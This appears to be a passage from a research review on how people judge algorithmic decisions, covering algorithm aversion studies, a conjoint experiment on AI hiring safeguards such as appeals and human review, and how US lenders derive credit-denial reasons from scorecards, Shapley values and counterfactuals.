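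In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion with Transparency*, Bohlen, Kruschel and colleagues (2025) repeated this experiment with a new task and tested whether showing people how a model works would do as well as giving them control over it. They recruited 300 people online and kept the 280 who passed two attention checks. Each participant forecast how many bikes people would rent in a particular hour, given the temperature, humidity, wind speed, weather, time of day and type of day. Participants could earn a bonus of up to £5 for accurate forecasts over 20 rounds. Everyone learned that average demand was 190 bikes and that the model's forecasts were off by 80 bikes on average.

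One group had to take the model's forecasts unchanged or do without them. A second group could move each forecast by up to 50 bikes. A third could change the forecasts freely and so had no need to choose for or against the model. About half the people in the experiment also saw the model's logic. The model adds up a separate contribution from each of the six inputs:

forecast = baseline + f₁(temperature) + f₂(humidity) + … + f₆(type of day)

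Because the contributions stay separate, the researchers could plot each one, and participants could see how much strong wind or a warm day changed the forecast.

Only the first two groups, 180 people in all, chose whether to use the model. Of those who could adjust it, 73.9% chose it, compared with 51.1% of those who could not, a difference unlikely to arise by chance (p = 0.003). Seeing the plots of the model's logic made almost no difference. Of those who saw them, 63.9% chose the model, compared with 60.2% of those who did not (p = 0.724).

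Letting people adjust the model also improved their forecasts. The average error was 128 bikes in the group that could not adjust the model, 110 in the group that could adjust it by up to 50, and 100 in the group that could adjust it freely. Most of the improvement from 128 to 110 probably came from more people using the model, rather than from the adjustments they made. If the model's error in these rounds was close to the advertised 80, people in the first group who forecast on their own must have been wrong by about 180 bikes on average. If those who rejected the model in the second group had the same average error, those who used and adjusted it were wrong by about 85, slightly worse than the model alone.

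The experiment shows that control helps, but it can't rule out that transparency helps too. A rough 95% confidence interval for the effect of the plots on people's choice runs from a fall of 11 percentage points to a rise of 18. For adjustment, the interval runs from a rise of 9 points to a rise of 37. People who saw the plots made slightly smaller forecasting errors, but Bohlen and colleagues calculate that they would have needed 1,289 participants to have a 95% chance of detecting an effect that small.

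Participants also saw the plots only once, before they knew they would have to choose, and nobody measured whether they studied them. The plots described the model in general, whereas a refused borrower wants to know why her own application failed, and that kind of explanation might have a different effect. Earlier research is mixed. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues (2021) found that people were not necessarily more likely to follow a simple, readable model than a black box, but Yeomans and colleagues (2019) found less aversion among people who understood a model's reasoning.

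Bike rentals are also a low-stakes subject. Filiz and colleagues (2023) varied how serious a decision's consequences were and found more algorithm aversion when they were more serious. Half of the participants in the bike experiment accepted a model they could not change, but that is weak evidence of how many would accept one for their own cancer diagnosis.

The larger problem is that these experiments give control to the person using the advice. In insurance, that person is the employee who reads the predicted discharge date, while the patient in the rehabilitation clinic cannot change it. Letting staff adjust a prediction may make them happier with the software without helping the patient. It may not improve decisions either. Sele and Chugunova, in *Putting a human in the loop* (2024), found that it increased uptake but made decisions less accurate. The closest a patient comes to having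 control is correcting her data or appealing. People may value these options for the same reason, but the bike experiment did not test them.

### When people prefer the algorithm

People sometimes follow an algorithm more readily than a person. Logg, Minson and Moore, in *Algorithm Appreciation* (2019), gave participants the same numerical advice and varied only its supposed source. Participants moved their estimates further towards the advice when they thought it came from an algorithm. This preference weakened when they had to choose between the algorithm's estimate and their own. Experienced forecasters relied on the algorithm less than ordinary people did, and were less accurate as a result.

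This is easier to reconcile with algorithm aversion than the two names suggest. The participants in *Algorithm Aversion* who rejected the algorithm had seen it make mistakes, while Logg and her co-authors offered advice without a record of errors. Responses also depend on what the algorithm is compared with. People may prefer an algorithm to a stranger's guess but still prefer their own judgement to the algorithm, since most people rate their own judgement generously.

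*The ABC of algorithmic aversion* (2024) goes further, questioning whether people prefer humans by default. Algorithms often give people less control and different benefits than human decision-makers do. When the experimenters varied benefits and control separately from who made the decision, these two factors explained acceptance much better than whether the decision-maker was human. If that is right, "people dislike machines" is a poor summary of the survey results, and people should show similar resistance to a human decision-maker who offers them no control.

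Whether someone prefers the algorithm can also depend on how the question is asked. Castelo, Bos and Lehmann (2019) had people rate their trust in human experts and in algorithms across 26 tasks, and human experts received higher ratings in 77% of them. Bo, Mok and Anderson (2026), in *Language Models Exhibit Inconsistent Biases Towards Algorithmic Agents and Human Experts*, asked eight language models, the kind of software behind chatbots, for ratings on nearly the same tasks. Every model rated human experts higher on average, by between 5 and 31 points on a 100-point scale.

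The researchers then replaced the question about trust with a bet. They showed each model ten past predictions by a human and ten by an algorithm, with the true outcomes, and asked it to bet $100 on either the human or the algorithm. One had been right 90% of the time and the other 50%. Each was the better predictor in half the trials, so an unbiased judge would have bet on each equally often. For predictions of reoffending, the models bet on the algorithm 69.6% of the time, and they also favoured it in the other five tasks.

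The experiment tested language models from mid-2024, so its results are not evidence about human psychology and may not hold for newer models. But the bias could affect decisions about people if an employer or insurer uses a language model to weigh a specialist's opinion against a score. The experiment also shows that the same subject can give opposite results when asked about trust and when making a choice with a track record to go on, and most attitude surveys ask only about trust.

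### Being treated as an average case

Patients are closer to the position of a decision subject, since the diagnosis is about them. *Resistance to Medical Artificial Intelligence* (Longoni, Bonezzi and Morewedge, 2019) found that people were less willing to use medical care from an automated provider than from a human one, and would pay less for it. The paper attributes this to "uniqueness neglect", the worry that a machine will overlook a patient's distinctive characteristics and circumstances.

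Several results support this explanation over a general dislike of machines. Resistance was stronger among people who considered themselves more unusual. It disappeared when the researchers described the automated care as personalised, when the patient was somebody else, or when the software only supported a doctor's decision. The last result is consistent with the Quinnipiac poll, in which 81% wanted a human and an AI tool together.

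The worry can be wrong, because software may take account of more facts about a patient than a hurried doctor does. But it is justified in the rehabilitation example, where the insurer's software uses only a patient's age, diagnosis and living situation and so doesn't account for whether she can climb stairs. She could judge whether the software overlooks something important if the insurer told her which facts the prediction uses. The effect of the word "personalised" is less reassuring, since a vendor could win patients over by changing the description without changing the software.

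### Believing that doctors are easier to understand

Cadario, Longoni and Morewedge found a different reason in *Understanding, Explaining, and Utilizing Medical Artificial Intelligence* (2021). People see algorithms as black boxes but overestimate how well they understand doctors' decisions. Participants asked to explain how a doctor reaches a diagnosis lost more confidence in their understanding than those asked to explain how an algorithm does. Because people wrongly believe they understand the doctor better, they are more reluctant to use the algorithm.

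Brief explanations of how the algorithm worked made people feel they understood it better and made them more willing to use it. In the bike experiment, by contrast, plots of the model's logic had no significant effect. The results may differ because studying six plots takes more effort than reading a short explanation, or because a patient choosing between a doctor and a machine is in a different position from a forecaster choosing between a machine and her own judgment. The bike experiment may also have been too small to detect an effect of ordinary size.

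The illusion shows a double standard, because people ask a machine for something they only imagine they get from a doctor, but this doesn't necessarily make their demand for explanations misguided. A patient can ask the doctor why, object to the answer and mention a symptom the doctor missed, all without understanding how doctors think. A short description of an algorithm doesn't let her do any of this, and may only give her a feeling of understanding.

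### Respect and individual consideration

In the experiments closest to the situation of refused applicants and borrowers, participants judge how just a decision about someone seems. Binns and colleagues (2018) ran three of these, using scenarios such as loan applications and insurance quotes. Their paper's title, *"It's Reducing a Human Being to a Percentage"*, comes from a participant's objection. Participants complained that the decisions were arbitrary, that the system generalised from other people, and that such treatment was undignified. Some also thought that automation made a decision less unjust.

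The researchers also varied the style of explanation, which mattered mainly when the same participant saw several styles and could compare them. A real applicant usually gets one letter, so a better format may do little for her sense of justice. This finding doesn't show whether the format helps her find a mistake.

Chun and colleagues (2024), in *What Algorithmic Evaluation Fails to Deliver*, also found that people miss respectful treatment and individual consideration when an algorithm evaluates them. This is close to the claim by Grant, Behrends and Basl that decision-makers owe people due consideration, but it describes how people feel rather than what they are owed. People can feel disrespected by a fair decision or find an unfair one acceptable because the letter was polite.

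These studies rely largely on imagined decisions, so they cannot show how people react after losing a job offer or a week of care. They do suggest that greater accuracy would not answer every objection. A lower error rate addresses the fear of mistakes, and software that uses more facts might address the fear of being treated as an average case, but neither gives an applicant the sense that somebody considered her. A manager who only glances at a score may not give her that sense either. Choice experiments can measure more directly how much accuracy or speed people would give up for a human decision or an appeal.

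## Choice experiments on which safeguards people value

When researchers ask about accuracy, explanations and human involvement separately, most people say they want all three. In a conjoint experiment, people have to choose between them. Researchers show each participant two options that differ in several features and ask which one they prefer. Because the researchers set every feature at random, they can use thousands of these choices to estimate how much each feature changes the chance that people pick an option.

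### A choice between two hiring systems

Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt (2026), in *Do job seekers value procedure in AI hiring only for error correction?*, gave 1,919 US job seekers eight of these choices each. Every hiring system had six features, and one of the choices was this:

| Feature | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Who decides | AI decides alone | AI suggests, human decides |
| Qualified applicants wrongly rejected | About 10% | About 30% |
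| Explanation | None | Meaningful explanation |
| Human assessment from the start (opt-out) | Available | Available |
| Human review after rejection (appeal) | Available | Available |
| Independent bias audit | Not available | Not available |

The job seekers chose which system they would prefer to be evaluated by. Someone who picks System A accepts an unexplained decision by software alone in exchange for a system that wrongly rejects 10 of every 100 qualified applicants instead of 30. Other choices could include an error rate of 20% or a third decision process, in which the AI screens applicants first and a human decides among those who pass.

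The researchers set the error rate separately from the other features, so systems with a human decision-maker were just as likely as the others to have the 30% error rate. This matters because people who object to automated decisions may simply expect software to make more mistakes.

### How much each feature counted

| Change to a hiring system | Rise in the probability that job seekers choose it |
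|---|---|
| AI suggests and a human decides, instead of AI alone | 0.287 |
| Wrongful rejections fall from 30% to 10% | 0.285 |
| AI screens first and a human decides, instead of AI alone | 0.257 |
| Appeal | 0.156 |
| Opt-out | 0.129 |
| Explanation | 0.128 |
| Independent bias audit | 0.068 |

For example, job seekers chose 57.9% of the systems that offered an appeal and 42.3% of those that did not, a difference of 15.6 percentage points. The 95% confidence intervals for the safeguards extend no more than 1.4 percentage points either side of the estimates.

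If the effects are additive, they also predict the sample choice above. System A gains 0.285 from its lower error rate, while System B gains 0.287 from the human decision-maker and 0.128 from the explanation. B is ahead by 0.130, so about 63% of job seekers should choose it. Sums like this become unreliable when one system is much better than the other, because a probability cannot exceed 1.

Human involvement therefore counted for about as much as cutting wrongful rejections by two thirds. Most respondents (77%) chose systems with a human more often than systems without one, so the average probably doesn't just reflect a minority with very strong preferences. The 77% is rough, because each person made only eight choices. The three quarters of respondents who said an AI system had already evaluated them wanted a human nearly as much as the rest did (0.269 against 0.282).

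When AI screens applications first, no human sees the ones it rejects, so an applicant who fails the screen is no better off than if AI had decided alone. Oddly, this arrangement was only 0.030 less popular than one in which AI merely makes suggestions. The gap did not widen at higher error rates, when having a human see every application would be more useful. Respondents may have expected to pass the screen, or may not have worked out which applications the human would see. Either way, an employer could gain most of the approval for human involvement without giving rejected applicants a human decision. The hiring tool with red, amber and green scores works much like this.

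The study is a preprint, posted in September 2026, and respondents made only hypothetical choices. They came from Prolific, an online recruitment platform, and do not represent all job seekers. They could not turn down both systems, and the safeguards cost them nothing. They learned only that a safeguard was available, not how well it worked.

Real applicants may also tolerate systems they object to. On a five-point scale, respondents averaged 2.85 on whether employers have the right to decide this way, but 3.24 on their intention to apply to employers that do. A large number of applications is therefore weak evidence that applicants accept an employer's methods.

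### Whether an appeal is worth more when errors are common

Psychologists have two main accounts of why people care about procedure. In the error-correction account, which Wang and colleagues trace to Thibaut and Walker's work in the 1970s, people value a procedure because it gives them control over the result. For example, they would value an appeal because it might reverse a mistake.

According to the standing account, associated with Lind and Tyler, people also value a procedure because it shows that an institution respects them. Earlier experiments support this account. Folger (1977) found that having a say reduced people's sense of injustice even when it did not improve the result. Lind, Kanfer and Earley (1990) found that having a say raised fairness ratings even when it came too late to change the decision.

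Varying the error rate is one way to test these accounts. Suppose 100 qualified people apply for jobs. At an error rate of 10%, ten of them need an appeal, and at 30%, thirty do. If people value appeals only for correcting mistakes, they should value an appeal up to three times as much at the higher rate. If they value appeals as a sign of respect, the error rate should make little difference.

The option to appeal raised the probability that respondents chose a system by 0.150 when the error rate was 10%. Wang and colleagues estimate that this effect changed by only 0.001 when the error rate rose to 30%. Respondents had clearly noticed the error rate, since it strongly affected their choices, but they did not value appeals more when there were more errors to correct.

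An imprecise study can produce an estimate close to zero even when there is an effect, so the researchers used an equivalence test. Before examining the data, they set 0.05 in either direction as the largest change they would treat as negligible. They then checked whether the whole 90% confidence interval for the change lay within that bound. Appeals (−0.020 to 0.022) and the opt-out (−0.016 to 0.026) would have passed even with a bound of 0.03. Explanations (−0.011 to 0.030) and audits (−0.009 to 0.032) passed at 0.05 but narrowly missed the stricter bound.

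The evidence from appeals is the most persuasive. The choice of bound is a judgment, and 0.05 is too generous for audits. An audit added only 0.066 at the lowest error rate, so the interval allows its value to rise by almost half. The opt-out is also a weaker test, because respondents never learned how often the human assessor makes mistakes. It is therefore unclear how much more they should want a human assessor when the software gets worse.

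People valued human involvement less at an error rate of 30% than at 10%, and the change fell outside the bound. Human involvement was worth 0.285 at 10%, 0.289 at 20% and 0.239 at 30%, an estimated change of −0.046 from 10% to 30%, with an interval from −0.067 to −0.025. This is the opposite of what the error-correction account predicts, because people who want a human mainly to catch the software's mistakes should want one more as mistakes become more common.

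The apparent decline in the effect of human involvement at the higher error rate may not be real. The published averages imply that respondents chose about 45% of AI-only systems with a 10% error rate and 20% of those with a 30% error rate. With a human involved, they chose about 74% and 44%. The increase in percentage points is larger at the 10% error rate, but human involvement multiplied the odds of choosing a system by similar amounts, about 3.4 and 3.1. When the researchers analysed odds instead of probabilities, the decline was no longer statistically significant (p = 0.21), and they draw no conclusion from it.

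Respondents did not value an appeal more when AI decided alone, even though no person had yet considered the case. Appeals were worth slightly more, by 0.025, when a human was already involved, but this difference was not significant in the analysis of odds either.

### Other ways to read the result

Wang and colleagues think the results fit the view that people value procedure partly for its own sake, but they mention two other possibilities. One is that people doubt appeals will work when a system makes many mistakes. Each percentage point of wrongful rejections lowers the probability of choosing a system by about 0.014, so an appeal that raises it by 0.15 is worth about as much as removing 10 or 11 points of error. For this doubt to explain the results, people would have to expect appeals to correct roughly every error when the error rate is 10%, but only about a third of errors when it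 is 30%.

Someone who valued appeals only for correcting mistakes would therefore have to believe that appeals fix every error in the better system but only a third in the worse one. An employer with careless software might well have careless reviewers, but few people can expect any reviewer to catch every error, so people probably value appeals partly for other reasons. This calculation is only a guide because it assumes that errors matter equally at rates below 10%, which the experiment did not test.

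The other possibility is that people take the offer of an appeal as a sign that the system is better than its stated error rate. Some evidence suggests that people do not fully accept stated error rates. Bansak and Paulson (2024), in *Public attitudes on performance for algorithmic and human decision-makers*, asked about 9,000 US adults to choose between decision-makers, including bank managers and algorithms that approve loans. The performance figures for both came from the same ranges. Even so, participants who believed that real managers are fairer and better at preventing defaults chose the manager 59% of the time. Those who believed the same of algorithms chose the algorithm 54% of the time. Job seekers may likewise have adjusted a stated error rate based on what they assumed about an employer that offers appeals.

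Applicants might also simply want a second chance at a favourable decision, which is different from wanting a correct decision or respect. If 100 people apply for one job, 99 will be refused however accurate the system is, so the value of another try hardly depends on the system's error rate. Lyons, Miller and Velloso (2023), in *Algorithmic Decisions, Desire for Control, and the Preference for Human Review*, propose that people prefer human reviewers because they expect humans to be easier to influence. In their online study, people with a greater desire for control over their lives had a stronger preference for human review.

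The hiring experiment is good evidence against the simplest error-correction account, but it cannot establish the standing account because it did not measure whether people felt respected. Whatever their reasons, job seekers did not value an appeal less when the system's error rate fell from 30% to 10%. Whether they would still value it as much at an error rate of 1% is unknown.

### Why studies disagree about human involvement

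In one experiment, human involvement raised the probability of choosing a hiring system by about 27 percentage points, but other experiments found a much smaller effect or none. Bansak and Paulson found that participants who had to choose between a human and an algorithm favoured the human by 4.3 points for loans and 7.6 points for decisions about jailing defendants before trial. An algorithm could overcome the preference for human loan managers by reducing defaults by roughly one percentage point.

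One reason for the difference is that participants in that study chose between an entirely human decision-maker and an entirely algorithmic one, while the job seekers could have a human who also used AI. Polls on medical scans suggest that many people prefer this combination to either alone. Another reason is that the study's participants were judging decisions about other people. They gave more weight to loan defaults than to wrongful refusals, which is reasonable for someone thinking about society but unlikely for someone who needs the loan.

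Yurrita, Draws and colleagues (2023), in *Disentangling Fairness Perceptions in Algorithmic Decision-Making*, found that human oversight had no detectable effect on how fair participants rated a loan decision procedure (p = 0.95). The 267 participants read about Kim, a fictional person whose bank had refused a loan for a house or a holiday. The researchers varied whether Kim received an explanation, whether a bank employee oversaw the algorithm, and whether Kim could contest the decision. In a further analysis, the data were about seven times as likely if oversight had no effect as if it had one.

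In this scenario, the employee looked at a case only when the algorithm was not confident about it. Wang and colleagues suggest that their result differed because their job seekers were choosing who makes the decision, while Kim's bank offered only supervision. Participants' comments support this explanation. Whether or not their version included oversight, 75 of the 267 asked for more human involvement, and some wanted a person to make every final decision.

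This cannot be the whole explanation, because job seekers also liked the arrangement in which AI rejects people before any human reviews them. The method probably matters too. Job seekers compared systems side by side, so the words "human decides" stood out against "AI decides alone", whereas each participant in the loan study saw only one version. Participants in the loan study also knew that Kim had already been refused, so any human oversight had not helped.

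In another experiment, reported in *Public attitudes value interpretability but prioritize accuracy in Artificial Intelligence*, Nussberger, Luo and colleagues (2022) asked 170 people how important it is that AI is explainable in 20 different uses. Half read about AI that makes recommendations to a person, and the other half about AI that decides on a person's behalf. The two groups gave similar ratings. This does not show that people don't care whether a human decides, because someone could strongly prefer a human decision-maker and still want an explanation in both cases.

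### What kind of review people want

Oversight had no effect in the loan study, but the option to contest the refusal clearly improved ratings of procedural fairness. Yurrita and colleagues tested two versions of this option. In one, the applicant could object and provide more information, and the same system would reassess the application. In the other, a person not previously involved would make a new decision from the original information. Participants rated the two versions about equally fair overall, although in an exploratory analysis they considered review by a new person more ethical.

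An appeal can make a procedure seem fairer, but participants still thought Kim had little say with either version. On a scale from −3 to 3, they rated Kim's ability to express views at −1.84 with no appeal, −0.81 with a reassessment and −0.65 with a new human reviewer. Their ratings of Kim's influence over the result also stayed well below zero.

People may value a slow appeal even less. According to Wang and colleagues, *What's the Appeal?* (2022), by Lyons and three co-authors, found that rejected borrowers cared more about the type and speed of a review than about who carried it out. In comments on Kim's loan, 47 participants mentioned speed as an advantage of leaving humans out. The appeals in the hiring experiment involved no delay, so 0.156 probably overstates the value of a review that takes weeks.

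### Accuracy, explanations and equal treatment

Whether the public prefers an opaque model or a less accurate one that people can follow depends on how the question is asked. Nussberger and colleagues asked 261 people to rate the importance of explanations for AI that was 60%, 70%, 80% or 90% accurate, in uses that included hiring and insurance claims. Average ratings were above "moderately important" at every level of accuracy and fell only slightly as accuracy rose. Similarly, the value of an explanation in the hiring experiment hardly changed with the error rate.

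In two further studies, participants used a slider to choose between an AI that was completely accurate but not at all explainable and one that was completely explainable but not at all accurate. On average, they favoured accuracy, both in a group of 112 and in one of 1,344. The preference was modest, about a quarter of a standard deviation. It was stronger when the stakes were high or the resource was scarce, even though people had rated explanations as more important in those cases.

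The ends of the slider are unrealistic, because explanations from a system that is never right would be of little use. In the hiring experiment, people valued an explanation about as much as a nine-percentage-point reduction in wrongful rejections. On that rough conversion, job seekers would tend to choose an opaque system over one that explained its decisions if it reduced the error rate from 30% to 10%, but not if it reduced it from 12% to 10%.

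People may also weigh accuracy differently in medicine. *Trading off accuracy and explainability in AI decision-making* describes two five-day citizens' juries in the UK, each with 18 members. The jurors favoured accuracy in healthcare, but elsewhere they valued explanations at least as much as accuracy. One reason they gave was that explanations help people learn and improve their future prospects. This is close to Vredenburgh's argument about adjusting to the rules, and it applies better to a refused borrower than to a patient with a tumour. The sample of 36 people was small, but they had far longer to think than people answering an online survey.

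People gave less weight to equal treatment of different groups when making choices than when asked about it directly. Asked about loans, 24% of participants in Bansak and Paulson's study said the most important goal was equal rates of wrongful refusal for white and minority applicants, while 18% said it was a low overall rate. In their choices, however, participants gave more weight to the overall rate. In the version about defendants, removing a 20-point gap between the groups mattered only as much as lowering both groups' rates of wrongful detention by three points. Participants had to work out the gap themselves, which may have reduced its influence, although those who spent longer on the survey gave it no more weight.

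*Public perception of accuracy-fairness trade-offs in algorithmic decisions in the United States* (Mourali, Novakowski and colleagues, 2025) also found that support for algorithms designed to reduce unequal effects fell sharply as the loss of accuracy grew. The low value that job seekers placed on bias audits fits this pattern, but it is a poor reason to drop the audits. They mainly help people in groups that a system treats badly, and most respondents may not expect to be among them.

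## Technical tests of the reasons given for a credit denial

The job seekers in the hiring experiment valued an explanation without knowing whether it would be true. Consumer credit is a good place to test whether explanations are true, because US lenders have had to give reasons for refusals since the 1970s and researchers can compare the reasons a tool produces with the behaviour of the model that made the decision.

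### The duty to state principal reasons

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act, as amended in 1976, and Regulation B, which implements it, cover anyone who applies for credit in the United States. A lender that refuses an application must send the applicant an adverse action notice within 30 days of having all the information it needs. The notice must state either the specific principal reasons for the refusal or the applicant's right to learn them. According to *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026), legislators required these notices because they expected lenders who had to explain themselves to discriminate less, and because they wanted applicants to learn where they had fallen short so that they could improve or correct a mistake.

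*Comment for 1002.9*, the official interpretation of the duty by the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the federal agency responsible for Regulation B, says that the reasons must accurately describe the factors the lender considered or scored. The lender may not leave out a factor that was a principal reason. If "age of automobile" was one, the lender must give it, even if the applicant cannot see what her car has to do with repaying a loan. When a loan officer decides without software, the reasons must come from what the officer reviewed.

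Under the rule quoted in America's Credit Unions' *Adverse Action... What's the Reason?*, a lender cannot simply tell an applicant that she failed to reach a qualifying score or did not meet its internal standards. But the lender need not explain how or why a factor counted against her, so it can give "length of residence" as a reason without adding "too short". The CFPB also considers it unlikely that listing more than four reasons will help the applicant.

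An accurate reason can be hard to state even when no algorithm is involved. ABA Banking Journal's *Compliance question of the month* (2026) describes a bank that refused a mortgage to a non-permanent resident with a good income because it could not tell whether the income would continue. The bank asked whether it could cite "insufficient income" or "immigration status". According to the column, neither was the actual reason, and the denial letter should refer to the continuation or stability of the income.

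On 12 May 2025 the CFPB withdrew its two circulars on credit denials that involve complex algorithms, along with dozens of other documents, according to its list of *Withdrawn Guidance*. The first, announced in May 2022, confirmed that lenders must give specific reasons even when they rely on such algorithms (CFPB, 2022). The second, released in September 2023 and later published in the Federal Register, dealt with lenders who pick reasons from the checklist in the bureau's sample forms when none of them fits (CFPB, 2024).

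The duty remains, because the circulars only interpreted it. Regulation B changed again on 21 July 2026. According to the law firm Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B*, the new rule removes the "effects test", under which a neutral lending criterion could be unlawful if it disproportionately affected a protected group. Shanklin and colleagues note that the rule keeps the notice requirement and the ban on intentional discrimination.

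The 2022 circular reminded lenders to "validate the accuracy" of techniques that only approximate a model, as *Machine Learning Explainability & Fairness* (Blattner, Stark and colleagues, 2023) points out. Lenders must still give accurate reasons, but they no longer have that explicit reminder to test the tool that produces them.

### Reasons from a points scorecard

Suppose Ana applies for a credit card. Her file shows two missed payments in the past year, a credit history of two years and four recent applications for credit. Her balances equal 85% of her credit limits, a figure lenders call utilisation. The lender's scorecard gives points for each of these four features and requires a total of 200 for approval.

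| Feature | Ana's points | Average for applicants who just passed | Points lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missed payments | 30 | 60 | 30 |
| Length of credit history | 20 | 45 | 25 |
| Recent applications | 30 | 45 | 15 |
| Utilisation | 42 | 52 | 10 |
| Total | 122 | 202 | 80 |

The lender denies the applicant credit and ranks the features by how many points she lost on each. If its letter gives two reasons, they are missed payments and length of credit history. Real scorecards have more features and letters may give four reasons, but the procedure is the same.

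The CFPB gives two methods as examples. One compares Ana with people who just passed, and the other compares her with all applicants, including those who passed easily. If all applicants average 62 points for missed payments and 60 for credit history, Ana is 32 points below average for missed payments and 40 below for credit history, so her short history becomes the main reason. Two lenders with identical scorecards could therefore both follow the official interpretation and put different reasons first.

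Little can go wrong apart from the choice of comparison. The score is a sum, so the points lost come directly from the scorecard's calculation, and Ana could check them by hand. This is a large part of the appeal of interpretable models.

### Dividing a machine-learning score among its inputs

Machine-learning models decide credit applications from hundreds of thousands of consumers and small businesses every week, according to FinRegLab's *Explainability & Fairness in Machine Learning for Credit Underwriting* (2023). These models can use combinations of features that a scorecard omits, which makes it harder to say how much each feature contributed to a decision.

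Suppose Ana's lender replaces its scorecard with such a model. The effect sizes below come from an example by Shanklin and colleagues. The lender compares Ana with an approved applicant whose risk score is 0. Ana's missed payments add 3 points of risk and her recent applications add 2.5. Her short history and high utilisation together add 4, but neither adds anything without the other. Her total is 9.5, and the lender refuses anyone above 6.

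Feature attribution divides the 9.5 points among the four features. The best-known way to do this uses Shapley values, which come from game theory, where they divide what a team has earned among its members. The lender starts with the approved applicant's file and replaces her entries with Ana's, one at a time, noting how much the score rises at each step. Because the rise can depend on what has already changed, the lender repeats this in every possible order, which for four features means 24 times. The feature's contribution is

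average over all orders of (score just after its entry changes − score just before)

Missed payments add 3 in every order. Utilisation adds 4 in the half of the orders where Ana's short history is already in the file and nothing in the other half, so it averages 2. Credit history also averages 2, since it adds 4 only when utilisation is already in the file. The contributions are 3 for missed payments, 2.5 for recent applications, and 2 each for utilisation and credit history, which add up to 9.5. A letter with two reasons would list missed payments and recent applications.

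Researchers at Wells Fargo proposed choosing the reasons given in notices this way, after grouping related features, and the bank applied for a patent on the method. With hundreds of features, trying every order would take too long, so tools such as SHAP estimate the averages.

### What would have changed the result

To build a counterfactual explanation for the same refusal, the lender changes one of Ana's entries to the approved applicant's value, leaves the others unchanged, and checks whether the model would now accept her.

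| Feature | Shapley value | Ana's risk score if only this feature changed | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missed payments | 3 | 6.5 | Refused |
| Recent applications | 2.5 | 7.0 | Refused |
| Utilisation | 2 | 5.5 | Approved |
| Length of credit history | 2 | 5.5 | Approved |

Ana can only lengthen her credit history by waiting, so the lender would probably cite her utilisation instead and tell her that she would have got the card if her balances had taken up 30% of her credit limits rather than 85%.

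Ana could thus receive three different letters. One based on the scorecard would cite missed payments and credit history, one based on the attribution would cite missed payments and recent applications, and one based on the counterfactual would cite utilisation. The scorecard letter differs partly because the scorecard is a different model. But the other two letters explain the same refusal by the same model, and both are correct. The attribution divides responsibility for the score, while the counterfactual identifies a change that would have reversed the decision.

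Which letter is more useful depends on what Ana wants to do with it. Suppose her utilisation is wrong because a bank reported one of her credit limits as far lower than it is. The attribution letter gives her no reason to check that entry, although correcting it would get her the card. The counterfactual letter directs her to it, but would not have helped if the mistake had been in the opening date of her oldest account, even though correcting that date would also have reversed the decision. The lender could better help her catch errors by showing her all four entries.

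The counterfactual is clearly best for Ana's next application because she can pay down a balance within months, while the missed payments and past applications will count less only as they age. The advice may still fail if the lender changes its model or cut-off before she applies again, or if another part of her file gets worse.

An applicant who wants to contest the decision as unfair or discriminatory needs to know what counted against her, whether or not she can change it. If the model had also used her age, a counterfactual limited to things she can change would never include it, but an attribution would if age contributed enough to the decision. Neither gives the lender's justification for using a factor, which Vredenburgh's normative explanation would require.

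### Whether the reasons match the model

An explanation is faithful if it accurately represents how the model behaved in a given case. In 2023 FinRegLab, a US non-profit research organisation, published a test of faithfulness by Blattner and colleagues, partly funded by JPMorgan Chase and Mastercard's charitable arm. Seven companies that sell explanation tools took part, and the researchers also included some open-source tools. They applied all the tools to the same models, which ranged from a logistic regression (a standard statistical formula) to a neural network with hundreds of features.

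The researchers built these models from real credit bureau records covering 2009 to 2017. They then sampled 3,000 credit card applicants whose chance of default was above 10% according to one of the models, and treated them as refused. They used each tool to identify four features that drove each refusal.

Nobody knew the true reasons, so Blattner and colleagues used two indirect tests. In the first, they looked for applicants who resembled the refused person on the four named features. If those features mattered, the model should have refused most of these applicants too. In the second, they changed the four features in the applicant's favour and measured how far the predicted risk of default fell. They compared this with the effect of changing four random features or four closely correlated ones.

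The best tools passed both tests, even on complex models, while others did no better than picking features at random. All the good tools used a version of SHAP and chose the features that raised the predicted risk most. The weaker ones either used LIME or ranked SHAP values by size regardless of direction. They worked adequately on simple models but did poorly on complex ones. Ranking by size alone could list a feature that counted strongly in the applicant's favour among the reasons for turning her down.

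In the second test, even good tools produced only small falls in risk. In a model with hundreds of features, each has little weight, and closely related features carry much of the same information. Changing the record of payments 30 days late has little effect if the records for 60 and 90 days stay the same.

Related features also explain much of the disagreement between tools. The more faithful tools often picked somewhat different features for the same applicant, but most of these differences disappeared when the researchers grouped related features, such as by treating all late mortgage payments as one reason. This is some evidence that the reasons are stable, but agreement between unrelated methods would be stronger evidence, since all these tools were versions of SHAP.

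The results do not show how often real letters are accurate. The researchers could compare tools with each other and with random choices, but they could not confirm that any tool had found the most important features. The credit bureau also required them to hide some feature names, so they could not test the last step, in which a lender translates the features into the phrases an applicant reads. That step may matter a great deal when a lender has to summarise a thousand features in four phrases.

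More fundamentally, measures of faithfulness can contradict each other. Shanklin and colleagues prove this for three common measures, two of which are easy to apply to Ana's case. Sufficiency measures how far the score falls when the features named in the letter stay the same and the rest take the approved applicant's values. A smaller fall is better. Comprehensiveness measures how far the score falls when only the named features take those values, and a larger fall is better.

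| Reasons in the letter | Fall when only these features stay (smaller is better) | Fall when only these features change (larger is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Missed payments and recent applications | 4.0 | 5.5 |
| Missed payments and utilisation | 6.5 | 7.0 |

The first letter is more faithful when measured by sufficiency, and the second is more faithful when measured by comprehensiveness. A lender that reports only one of these measures may therefore show little more than that its tool scores well on that measure.

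Shanklin and colleagues still consider faithfulness meaningful, but they think the general requirement leaves some choices open. The purpose of the explanation can settle some of these, such as which applicant to use for comparison. The Wells Fargo researchers illustrated their method with a very favourable profile, at the 75th percentile on every feature, although their procedure allows others. Shanklin and colleagues argue for a profile near the approval line, because the letter should tell applicants where they fell short of qualifying.

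This choice can change Ana's letter even when her file and the model stay the same. Suppose the approved applicant also has a short credit history, but low utilisation. That applicant's risk score is still 0, because a short history alone adds nothing. The Shapley calculation now assigns all 4 points to utilisation, which becomes the first reason.

It is harder to decide how to treat features that act together. Dividing the 4 points between them avoids counting the points twice, but it hides the correction that would help Ana most. Ranking features by the effect of correcting each one alone fails when a model adds a penalty if either of two things is wrong, and both are. Correcting one leaves the penalty in place, so neither appears to matter. The paper offers no rule that handles both cases, and its argument is mathematical and legal, without tests on real applicants.

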